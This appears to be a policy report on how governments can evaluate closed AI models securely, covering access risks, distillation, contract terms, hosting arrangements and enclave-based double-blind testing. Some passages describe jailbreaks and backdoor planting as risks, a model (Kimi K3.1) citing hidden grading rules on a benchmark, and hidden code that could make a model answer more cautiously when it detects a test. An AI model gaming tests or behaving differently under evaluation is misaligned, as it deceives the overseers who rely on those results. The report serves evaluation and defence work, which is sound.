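How CAISI judges a model is also unclear. Cybersecurity Dive quoted Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, as saying that capability assessments "are only as good as the threat models behind them" and that CAISI should publish what it tests for. NIST's announcement later disappeared from its website. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the unit to report informally to one of its offices. A foreign government that hoped to rely on CAISI's findings instead of running its own tests might not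 be able to see them, and if it could, it would have to consider how independent they are.

### The RUSI taskforce's map of the risks

The paper by Hurel and colleagues sets out more systematically what a developer risks. It came out of a RUSI taskforce that held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, among them evaluators, security specialists and people from the AI companies. Participants and other specialists then reviewed drafts in early 2026. The taskforce sorted the risks into seven categories:

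- model theft, in which someone obtains a working copy by taking the weights or by imitating the outputs
- capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model
- model manipulation, such as planting a backdoor or removing safety controls
- jailbreaks and other ways round the safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive information
- credential compromise, in which an intruder gets hold of an evaluator's passwords or keys
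- access persistence, in which an evaluator's access stays open after the test ends and someone exploits it

They treat weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the other seven.

Model weights can leak without espionage. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Meta could not recall the copies. A developer that gives its weights to a government accepts the same risk, even if it fully trusts the government's intentions.

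The taskforce then built a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. The paper's summary lists six kinds of access, from simple queries to the computing infrastructure. The matrix has eight rows because it splits some of these, for example by separating reading the model's internals from changing them. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, "medium" that the access helps an attacker substantially but isn't the main route, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. The ratings are expert judgements, which the paper calls indicative, and they don't estimate how often an attack will happen.

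The taskforce rates the risk of model theft as high when someone can read the model's internals. If a government is allowed to read the weights to look for a backdoor, an employee, or an intruder who has broken into the employee's computer, could copy the whole model. The paper's technical countermeasures are secure enclaves, which could allow deeper access without exposing the weights, and computing environments that block file exports. It also lists personnel screening, session logs and contracts that require the tester to destroy data.

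The developer can also let evaluators send in an analysis and receive only the result, but the results can still leak information about the model. For example, researchers have shown that token probabilities can reveal part of a model's internal dimensions.

A tester who can only send queries is less dangerous, and the taskforce rates the risk of model theft in that case as medium. The tester cannot copy the model file but can ask many questions, save the answers and train another model to give similar ones. The paper proposes limits on the number of queries, access that covers only the agreed evaluation, and watermarks, which are statistical patterns in the output that help trace its source. Evaluators would also need rules for storing transcripts safely.

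The taskforce rates the danger of manipulation by someone who can change the model's internals as high, but its table of countermeasures has no row for manipulation. In testing, evaluators can guard against this danger by fine-tuning a separate copy and deleting it afterwards, so that their changes never reach the version that customers use.

Two limits affect how far a government can use this work. Google, which supported the project, has an interest in how people view access to its models, though RUSI states that the views are the authors' own. More importantly, the taskforce's work on private evaluators excluded government regulators and law enforcement. A state may be able to protect a model better than a private laboratory can, with guarded buildings and cleared staff, but it may also have an intelligence service that would like to keep a copy of the model. A developer can sue a private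 evaluator that breaks its contract, while a foreign government may be immune or may control the courts that would hear the case.

### Distillation

Even black-box access exposes the developer to the risk of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. A company writes or collects a large number of prompts, sends them to the stronger model and trains its own model to give the same answers. The resulting model is not an exact copy, but it can gain a good part of the original's skill for much less than the original cost.

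The extra outputs that make an evaluation more accurate also make distillation more efficient. A weaker model trained on plain answers learns which token the stronger model chose at each step. If the tester can also see token probabilities, the weaker model can learn from the same query how likely every alternative was. A full chain of thought shows how the stronger model worked through a problem.

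Distillation became a diplomatic issue before it had much to do with testing. In 2025 OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated queries to distill OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues point out that OpenAI alleged abuse of its service, not illegal access. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

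Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an unnamed American official who said the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told the agency it was one factor among several. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict using it to build competing models.

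The risk of distillation is a weak reason to refuse a government evaluation of a model that is already on sale. An evaluation probably needs far fewer prompts than a distillation campaign, and a narrower range of them, and anyone who wanted the outputs could buy them. The developer has a stronger reason to refuse if the model is unreleased, or if the tester wants the chain of thought or a version without safeguards, because customers cannot buy those.

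The case for limiting the total amount of model output is strongest when the government also wants to keep its prompts secret. A developer looks for distillation largely by monitoring who asks what, which it can't do if the tester hides the prompts. A limit would help because the developer can count tokens without reading them. The parties could base the limit on the size of the planned tests, with some room for repeats.

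### The terms of a testing agreement

According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Through these contracts, the developer can influence when a test happens, what it covers and what the tester publishes. A few terms are likely to be disputed in almost any such negotiation, because each side has a good reason to want the opposite of the other.

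Developers and testers disagree about who may see the logged prompts. The developer wants a record of the tester's sessions, especially if the model has no safeguards, so that it can detect distillation, a stolen password or an evaluator who uses the model for a real attack. The tester fears that this record will reveal its test questions or a list of weaknesses in the country's payment system. The parties could agree that the developer logs only who connected, when, and how much text the model produced, while the tester keeps the full transcripts and opens them to a joint inquiry if something goes wrong. The risk for the developer is that it might discover misuse late.

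Each side wants the other to delete its records of the test. Outputs from a model without safeguards can include working attack code or advice on pathogens, so the developer wants the tester to destroy them soon after the test. The tester needs them to defend its findings and to compare the next model with this one. The tester also wants the developer to delete the prompts immediately, partly because a court could order the developer to hand over whatever it keeps. The developer may answer that it cannot investigate a breach without any records. Setting different retention periods for different kinds of material, with the most dangerous outputs deleted first, would be more sensible than a single rule.

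Testers also want a fixed version of the model, which they may need again months later, after the developer has replaced it. Keeping an old version running takes up expensive chips, and that version may contain a flaw the developer has since fixed. The developer also will not want to promise to keep a product unchanged for long. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. For this to work, the developer would have to give each version an identifier and tell the tester about changes, which costs much less than keeping the old model in service.

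A tester's credibility depends most on the terms of publication. If the developer can veto reports, other people have no reason to believe the favourable ones. The developer worries that a report will reveal trade secrets or ways to get past its filters, or that errors will damage its reputation before it can correct them. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct facts but not influence the conclusions. Auditors could publish a shortened version, while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full one. This seems fair, provided somebody other than the developer decides what to cut.

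A tester's own government can be just as restrictive. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI had been fairly open about foreign models until then. The U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026) credits it with publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and publishing research on serious security vulnerabilities.

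The framework under the order is secret too. The White House finalised it in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the head of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Some secrecy is reasonable in a test of hacking ability, because a published threshold might help a developer stay just under it, but an ally gains nothing from the test if it can see neither the test nor the result.

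Both sides can easily agree in principle that testers should report flaws, since both want the developer to repair a broken safeguard. Hurel and colleagues propose that evaluators report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours, with legal protection for those who act in good faith. A government may still hesitate, because a detailed report can reveal how it tests, and an intelligence agency that finds a reliable way round a model's safeguards may prefer to keep it to itself. The developer may want the tester to stay silent in public until the repair is ready, so a tester would be wise to ask for a deadline.

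The agreement needs a separate rule for flaws that the model finds in other software. The agency has no reason to tell the model's developer about a flaw in the national payment system. But when a flaw is in a program that banks use worldwide, its maintainers need to know quickly, and the agreement should leave the agency free to tell them.

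## Where can the model run, and who controls it there?

A closed model can run in several kinds of place, from a data centre abroad to a computer that the government owns, and the testers can also travel to the developer. If the developer runs the machine, it can secretly break a promise to delete prompts or to leave the model unchanged during a test. Breaking such a promise is much harder when the machine is in the government's own building.

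In practice, the ability to read, change or stop a model depends on five powers: owning the hardware, holding the encryption keys, seeing the logs, installing updates and switching the model off. Different parties often hold these powers, so knowing that a model runs in India, or that a government owns the server, is not enough to establish who controls the model.

### On the provider's machines

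The simplest arrangement is a remote service whose provider agrees to delete each prompt and answer once it has replied. The provider then has no text to hand over if a court order arrives later. But the prompt is still readable on the foreign server during inference, and the agency can't check from outside that the provider deleted it.

A no-retention promise may also have exceptions. *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공* (최, 2026), a Korean news report, describes the terms for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, a separate set of data centres opened in January 2026. By default, AWS keeps no prompts or outputs, gives its own operators no access to them and doesn't share them with the model's maker. For certain models, however, it may keep limited data to detect abuse. An abuse detector could well flag a request to find holes in banking software, so a cyber agency should ask which models the exception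 covers before it sends any code.

The provider of a remote service can switch it off at any time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the customer. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended two models after an American order barred foreign nationals from using them. According to Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, Anthropic suspended them for everyone because it could not enforce the order selectively. Anthropic believed that the order stemmed from a narrow jailbreak, in which a user asks the model to read a particular codebase and identify its flaws. A cyber agency that scans payment code routinely makes almost the same request.

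A local cloud region puts the machines inside the country, but a foreign company still controls them. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude models would run in India through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's platform for renting AI models. Shinde reported in *Claude AI Gets India Data Residency* (2026) that the service would process prompts and responses inside the country, and that the National Payments Corporation of India and several banks were already using Claude. According to Lakshmi T, the service was running by the middle of the month on capacity that Anthropic rents from AWS.

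Local inference keeps prompts in India, whereas OpenAI's Indian offer kept files in the country but sent prompts abroad. It also helps banks comply with the Reserve Bank of India's requirement that companies store payment-system data only in India. But AWS still owns and administers the hardware, Anthropic still decides which model versions to offer, and either company can end the service.

The local service also does not include Mythos, the model that the payments corporation asked for. Anthropic offers a restricted version, Mythos Preview, through a separate, invite-only programme called Project Glasswing. As of August, a handful of Indian agencies and companies had access to Mythos Preview, while the full Mythos 5 was open only to selected American organisations. Everyone else in India had to use Claude's public models.

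Customers should also check that a domestic region processes every prompt inside the country, because cloud companies can automatically spread requests over data centres in several countries. AWS doesn't offer this routing option in its European Sovereign Cloud. When it added Google's Gemma 4 there in September, it confined inference to a single region in the German state of Brandenburg. AWS employees who live in the EU run the service and handle support, and the company is gradually moving to a staff of EU citizens. These terms are stricter than those of an ordinary region, but Gemma 4 is an open-weight model, so a government could have run it without AWS.

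### A cloud run by a national operator

Some governments want a domestic company to run the cloud, with the foreign company supplying only the technology. In November 2026 Google announced at a summit in Brussels that it planned to bring Gemini, its main family of closed models, to Google Cloud Dedicated, a product of this kind. According to *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, a local partner does most of the operating, can keep the system running for up to 12 months with no connection to Google, and can block updates in extreme cases. LeMagIT's *Cloud « souverain »* (2026) names the French defence company Thales and its cloud subsidiary S3NS as partners on which Google relies in Europe.

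Google also lets the customer or the local partner keep the root keys outside Google's infrastructure. A cloud typically encrypts stored files with many separate keys and encrypts those keys with a root key, so a company without the root key cannot open the files. This protects stored files but not prompts during inference, so the agency still has to trust the operator's staff, who would at least be local employees.

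The 12 months would matter most in a dispute. If the US government ordered Google to stop serving a European country, the local operator could keep the model running while that country's government negotiated or looked for a replacement. But without updates, the system would receive no security fixes, and after a few months a competent intruder might be able to break in.

For Gemini, this is still only a plan. Google has given no launch date and has told its partners that deployments in strictly regulated markets such as France will still need approval for each project. It has not yet shown how it will protect the weights on machines that another company administers abroad. A developer that cannot cut off a customer for a year may prefer to keep its strongest models out of such a cloud.

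### A server on government premises

Google Distributed Cloud is Google's best-documented product for running a closed model in the customer's own building. Google sells a connected version and an air-gapped version, which has no network connection to the outside. The two versions give the government very different amounts of control, even if they are installed in the same locked room.

For the connected form, the customer buys the hardware. Google Cloud's *How it works* specifies a single Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, and Google will not run the model on anything else. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* explains that a Google technician then visits to install the software, which Google continues to manage. Prompts and answers stay on the customer's local network. The model runs in confidential virtual machines, a type of secure enclave, which protect the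 weights and the prompts while the chips process them.

The server has to prove to Google, continuously and over the internet, that nobody has tampered with this environment. If the connection fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. Even a government that owns and guards the server therefore needs a working link to Google to keep the model running. This makes continued access less secure than it would be under the planned national cloud, although the government owns more of the equipment.

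Half an hour is short for a network fault. A link that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for about 130 minutes in 90 days. If those minutes came in one stretch, the server would stop after the first 30 and do nothing for the remaining 100. The documentation lists only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Google's line of smaller, faster models. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announced a preview of newer Flash models for connected customers with more recent Nvidia chips.

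The air-gapped form needs no link to Google. Google surveys the site for space, power and cooling, and a hardware company then delivers complete racks. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, the customer downloads the software on a machine with internet access, copies it to a portable drive and carries the drive to the isolated system. Staff there calculate a checksum, a short code derived from the file's contents, and compare it with the expected value. If the two match, the file probably did not change on the way, but the software could still have had faults or backdoors when Google released it.

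The government gets most of the five powers in this arrangement. It can hold its encryption keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device on the premises. Administrators can audit the use of those keys or delete them, according to Google Cloud's *Encryption at rest*. Deleting a key makes the data it protected unreadable, so the government can quickly clean up after a test. The system keeps its logs locally for as long as the customer chooses. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* describes the system as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Google says it cannot shut the system down remotely.

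A small agency may lack the staff to run the servers day to day, but a national operator can do it instead. In Luxembourg, Telindus' *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* offers the disconnected cloud run by a trusted local provider. The agency would then have to vet the provider's employees, since they could see the machines and perhaps the logs.

Governments already use these products for sensitive work. Google Cloud says the American government has authorised the air-gapped form for Secret and Top Secret missions. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singaporean state bodies among the early adopters of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud: the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, GovTech Singapore and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency. So at least one foreign government has obtained a closed American model for its own premises, whether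 air-gapped or not.

Google's air-gapped models have fallen behind its newest ones. In 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, would be the first closed frontier model to run on customers' premises. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported the general release of air-gapped Gemini that August. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash was the new addition at the end of October 2026. By then Google had already moved on to Gemini 4. The air-gapped platform also runs open models from the Gemma and Mistral families.

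Disconnecting a system from the network doesn't remove every route for an attacker. Google Cloud itself cites Stuxnet, the malicious software that reached isolated industrial equipment in 2010 through the supply chain and deceived employees, and warns of insiders, physical tampering and infected hardware. Portable drives are an obvious weak point because every update comes in on one and the list of flaws may leave on another. However, the government controls both transfers and can search the courier.

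### Weights on a government's own computer

In the most independent arrangement, the developer installs its weights on a computer the government already owns and runs. The public precedent is an American agreement from January 2025, in which OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* says the company would work with Microsoft to deploy "o1 or another o-series model", and that scientists from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share it.

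Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it had moved its Venado computer to a classified network and, by late August, was running OpenAI's o3 on it. The laboratory planned to use the machine to study subjects such as the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats. Its director, Thom Mason, said this was the first time anyone had used OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computing resource of this kind. According to TechTarget, OpenAI did not then support on-premises installation of its latest models for ordinary customers.

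Venado is much larger than a single agency needs to run a model. It has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips and was the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world at the time. A government testing a model could use far fewer chips. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, can run on an eight-chip server, though a bigger model or a heavy scanning job would need more.

Neither party has published the terms that would matter most to another government. These include whether laboratory staff have full access to the weights or OpenAI has sealed them so that staff can only send prompts, and whether the contract requires the laboratory to delete the model after some period. It is also unclear how newer models reach the classified network, and a government that keeps running o3 has a model well over a year old.

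This precedent is of limited use to a foreign government, because at Los Alamos the testing government is also the developer's home government. The weights never left the United States, the staff hold American clearances, and a thief would face an American court. If OpenAI put the same weights on a computer in Delhi or Canberra, it would lose all three protections and would probably need the US government's permission first. The case does show that a developer will put closed weights on a machine it doesn't own if it trusts the owner enough.

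### Testers at the developer's site

Instead of sending the model to testers, the developer can have them travel to its site and work on its machines in a guarded room. The weights stay where they are, so the developer can more safely allow white-box access. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation for security because it gives full control over who can access the weights and training data.

Tlaie and Farrell call sending inspectors abroad to test AI models "currently unfeasible" as a general system, and cite no government that has done it. States may see foreign inspectors as an intrusion on their sovereignty and suspect them of spying. The International Atomic Energy Agency has the authority to send nuclear inspectors across borders, but AI has no equivalent. Tlaie and Farrell want governments to create one, and suggest that developers voluntarily invite foreign testers in the meantime.

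On-site testing protects the developer's secrets better than the government's. Every prompt passes through the developer's hardware, and the testers must bring their material into a foreign jurisdiction. They can insist that the developer wipe the disks in front of them, but they can't easily rule out a hidden copy. The arrangement suits a search for backdoors, where testers can use invented prompts, but is a poor choice for scanning a payment system.

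### The arrangements compared

The table shows who normally holds each power. Contracts are mostly confidential, so the entries for the remote service, the Indian region and Venado are based partly on how such systems usually work. "Keys" means the keys to stored data.

| Arrangement | Owns the hardware | Holds the keys | Sees the logs | Installs updates | Can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
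| Remote service, no retention | Developer or cloud company, abroad | Provider | Provider, mostly without the text of prompts | Developer | Developer or cloud company |
| Local region of a foreign cloud (Claude on AWS in India) | Cloud company | Cloud company, or customer for its own files | Cloud company and customer; developer if the terms allow | Developer and cloud company | Developer or cloud company |
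| National operator (Google Cloud Dedicated, Gemini planned) | Operator or cloud company, by contract | Customer or operator | Operator and customer | Google supplies them; operator can block them | Operator; Google's absence takes effect after up to 12 months |
| Connected server on government premises (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Government | Government for its own files | Government for prompts; Google for the server's status | Google | Government or Google; also a network fault of over 30 minutes |
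| Air-gapped racks on government premises (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | Google supplies them; ownership by contract | Government | Government or its operator | Google supplies them; government or operator carries them in | Government or its operator |
| Government's own computer (o3 on Venado) | Government | Government | Government | Developer supplies them; government installs them | Government |
| Testers at the developer's site | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

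The developer's home government doesn't appear in the table because it usually acts through a company. It can order a developer or cloud company to use whatever switch that company has. Where the company has no switch, as with the air-gapped racks, the home government can still forbid new versions, repairs and spare parts.

### A banking test that must stay secret for 90 days

Suppose a cyber agency wants a model to search the core software that several banks share, and the banks need 90 days to fix the flaws it finds. Until they finish, nobody outside the agency and the banks may read the code, the prompts or the list of flaws. The model also has to stay available throughout, because engineers will want to scan each fix, preferably with the same version of the model that found the flaw.

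The remote service fails on secrecy because a foreign server would hold banking code in readable form whenever the agency sent a prompt. A no-retention promise cuts that exposure from months to minutes but doesn't remove it. If the provider kept flagged prompts for, say, 30 days, a prompt from day 10 would survive until day 40, when most of the flaws might still be unfixed. The service could also become unavailable, and a suspension like Anthropic's in June, which lasted almost three weeks, would take up nearly a quarter of the 90 days. Sending testers to the developer would expose the code too, since it would have to leave the country with them.

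Running Claude in AWS's Indian region would satisfy a rule that the code must stay in India, but it would satisfy this one only if the agency could verify that staff at Anthropic and AWS cannot read the data the machines process. AWS says its operators have no such access in its European Sovereign Cloud, but the agency cannot check that for itself. The two American companies would also still be able to turn the model off.

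A national operator could qualify. The agency would vet the operator's staff, have the root key held outside Google's systems, cut the link to Google on the first day and block updates until the last day. Twelve months of independent running is about four times as long as the agency needs. But the agency can't choose this option for Gemini until Google launches the service.

The connected server protects secrecy well, if the agency trusts software that Google manages and that constantly exchanges data with Google. It fails on availability, because Google or a damaged cable could stop the work within the hour.

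The air-gapped racks meet both conditions, and a foreign government can apparently buy them today. The agency would have to install them before the 90 days began, since the site survey and delivery take time. It would also have to security-clear everyone who administers them, refuse any updates during the test that would change the model, and treat any drive that leaves the room as secret. A government's own computer would also qualify under the same conditions if a developer agreed to supply the weights, but the documented case of this is at an American laboratory.

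The agency gives up some capability, though perhaps less than it fears. Google offers Flash Cyber, a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash specialised in finding flaws, only to governments and trusted partners in a pilot programme. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* reports a test on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Flash Cyber made 55 confirmed findings, and the standard 3.5 Flash, the version Google has announced for air-gapped customers, made 47. However, ten of Flash Cyber's findings appeared in no other model's results, and an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. The figures are also Google's own and cover a single program, which may not resemble banking software.

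The agency could therefore scan in two stages. It would run the air-gapped model first and let the banks fix the flaws it found. It could then send the repaired code to a stronger remote model, if the banks can accept that a foreign company might see the code. The most obvious flaws would be fixed by then, so a leak would do less damage. However, any new flaw the stronger model found would start another 90-day period, and this time a copy of the finding would be on a foreign machine from the start.

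## How can a secure enclave hide the test from the developer and the model from the tester?

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read. A developer can send its model's weights into the enclave, and a government can send in its test prompts. The model answers the prompts there, without the developer seeing the test material or the government seeing the weights. Google and four partners tested a small commercial model this way in the summer of 2026, and they call the method double-blind evaluation.

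The method is meant to solve what Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the mutual privacy problem. A privacy problem arises when the evaluator requires information that the model's owner wants to keep from them. The problem is mutual if the owner also requires information that the evaluator wants to keep private. "Information" here includes objects, such as weights or a set of questions, and assurances, such as proof that an evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits.

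The developer mostly needs assurances, but the obvious way to get them is to watch the tester's sessions, which reveals the questions.

Existing arrangements tend to protect only one side. A remote service protects the weights, but the tester has to rely on a promise that the test data won't be retained. In NIST's voluntary *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* programme, developers submit models for testing on unseen data in a sequestered environment. This keeps the data secret, but the developer has to hand over the model. Bucknall and colleagues also consider a neutral intermediary who sees both the model and the test, but they expect political resistance because developers would lose some control. It seems especially hard to find an intermediary that both an American company and the Indian government would trust with their secrets.

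### How test questions get into training

A model that has trained on a test question may answer it correctly from memory. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of this by measuring how accurately 31 models could predict the text of mathematics benchmarks. It found many cases in which developers seemed to have trained on benchmark data, sometimes including the test questions.

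The leaks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) are much more blatant. The researchers tested four public base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after the answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake in one problem. A comparable DeepSeek model reproduced 9 per cent. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last of the four. This correction is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those questions without the leak.

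The same paper followed up an earlier finding about Kimi K3.1, a Chinese model. In 23 per cent of its attempts at Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, K3.1 mentioned grading rules that nobody had given it, which its predecessor never did. When the researchers asked K3.1 to list its instructions for a task that asks for a harmony in the style of Bach, it included the exact ranges for four voices that the hidden grading program checks, although the instructions contain no ranges.

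*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured how a leaked test affects scores by training small models on text with 0 to 3,162 added copies of a mathematics test. With up to about ten copies, scores stayed close to those of a model that had not seen the test, but at around 100 they jumped to the maximum. Rewording the problems or changing their numbers eliminated the gain, so the models had memorised the solutions rather than become better at mathematics.

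This suggests that training once on a stray log of a tester's questions might not raise a model's score much, but training on it repeatedly would. However, the largest of these models had 344 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), tiny by current standards, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Training on more fresh text reduced this gain.

HumanEval and most of the other tests in these studies are public, so a developer can train a model on them by accident when using data from the web. None of the studies documents a developer training on questions that a tester sent through its service. But an outsider would struggle to notice if one did, and benchmark makers already take precautions. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version, because the makers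 did not want to expose the fully private one to a commercial service.

Evaluators may want to hide their methods as well as their questions. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, then adjusted the engine's emission controls in response. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

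A leak of a government's test questions can do harm even if no model trains on them, because the questions themselves may contain dangerous information, such as details about a pathogen.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

The operator of an ordinary computer can read a customer's data in memory, or run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the Google pilots, describes how an enclave guards against both.

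Protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip at the factory. The chip uses them to derive a private key, which signs messages, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to forge one. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each chip's public key, so an outsider can tell that a signature came from a genuine chip and not from a program that imitates one.

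When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key for it and uses that key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in main memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it saves to disk. An operator who took out the memory modules or the disk would find only encrypted data.

Encrypted memory is no help if the software inside the enclave sends the prompts to the developer. The tester therefore has to know exactly which software is running. Establishing this takes three further steps:

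- **Measurement.** As the machine starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of software before that layer takes control. The layers run from the firmware through the operating system to the application. A hash is a kind of checksum, and changing a single character of a file produces a different one. The chip's key signs the list of hashes, and the signed list is the attestation report.
- **Reproducible builds.** A hash shows that the enclave is running some particular file, but not what the file does. If the software's makers publish the source code and a build process that always gives the same result, anyone can build the file and compare hashes. The tester can then read the source, or pay an expert to read it, and know that it matches what is running.
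- **Verification.** Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It also supplies a random number that has to appear in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. Only if everything matches does it send its data.

The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. Each party encrypts its data with that key, so only the enclave can decrypt it.

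If a developer adds one line to the software to save a copy of every prompt, the file's hash changes, the payment agency's check fails, and the agency sends nothing. The agency runs this check itself, so it doesn't have to trust one run by the developer or anyone else.

The approved software must also prevent anyone from logging in. If an administrator could log in remotely after the check, they could change the program while everyone still relied on the old hash. Enclaves therefore run modified operating systems with remote login, keyboard and screen disabled.

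The parties have to trust Intel or AMD to some extent, because the lowest layers of software, inside the processor, are closed-source. They can reject a version that is too old, and these layers are the same for every customer, so an operator can't give one victim a special version. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. That assumes the operator can't defeat the hardware alone, but researchers have found ways to extract secrets from earlier enclaves.

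If the hardware is secure, an enclave also reduces the risk from foreign court orders, because it protects prompts during inference the way customer-held keys protect stored files.

### Approving code that neither side will show

An enclave by itself protects one customer from the machine's operator, but a double-blind evaluation must also protect its two customers, the developer and the tester, from each other.

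Trask and colleagues begin with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Both read the program, check the signed hash and send in their balances. The same scheme would work for a model and a set of questions if both sides were willing to publish all their code.

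The developer and the tester usually don't show each other all the code that would run in the enclave, because the developer's inference code, which runs the model, contains trade secrets, and the tester's scoring code may show what the test looks for. Each side would therefore have to approve a program it hasn't fully read.

The solution is to restrict what the hidden code can do. Any program is made of smaller operations, and the most basic ones are not secret. Inference code consists largely of standard calculations from public software libraries, such as adding two tables of numbers, but the same libraries also contain operations that open a network connection. The parties therefore agree on a list of permitted operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The developer then hides the sensitive parts of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that those parts use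 only operations on the list. The tester can't see how the model works but knows that the code can't send the questions to anyone.

The tester can hide parts of its scoring code in the same way, but its list has to be stricter because the tester receives the results. Even a simple instruction to copy numbers into the results file could give the tester the model's weights.

A list of this kind controls where data can go, but it doesn't rule out hidden code designed to mislead the tester. For instance, a developer could use only permitted calculations to make the model answer more cautiously when a prompt looks like a test question. The tester would have to look for that in the model's answers.

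OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has turned the method into a procedure for its program PySyft:

1. The developer and the tester agree to run the test and assemble their material.
2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a rented cloud machine, and pays for it.
3. Each asks the enclave for the signed hash of its software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the questions to practise on.
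5. Each uploads its code, with any redactions, and its secret material.
6. Each reviews and approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

Sending the result only to the tester is safest. If the developer also received a copy, the developer's hidden code could secretly include the test questions in it.

The party that starts the enclave can switch it off, but has no other special privilege. A government that fears losing access halfway through a test therefore has a reason to host the enclave itself, on its own territory. In principle, it could do so without being able to read the weights. The developer would then depend on the hardware to protect the weights, its most valuable secret, from a foreign state with physical possession of the machine.

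### The 2024 trial with stand-ins

OpenMined first tried the procedure for AI testing in 2024 with Anthropic and AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a very small test. It used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, instead of an Anthropic model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, instead of a secret government test. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an Nvidia H100, the first graphics chip (GPU) to support this kind of protection.

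The researchers mainly wanted to know whether two organisations could agree on a computation. Drafting, approving and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives a less precise figure of under two hours for running the evaluation.

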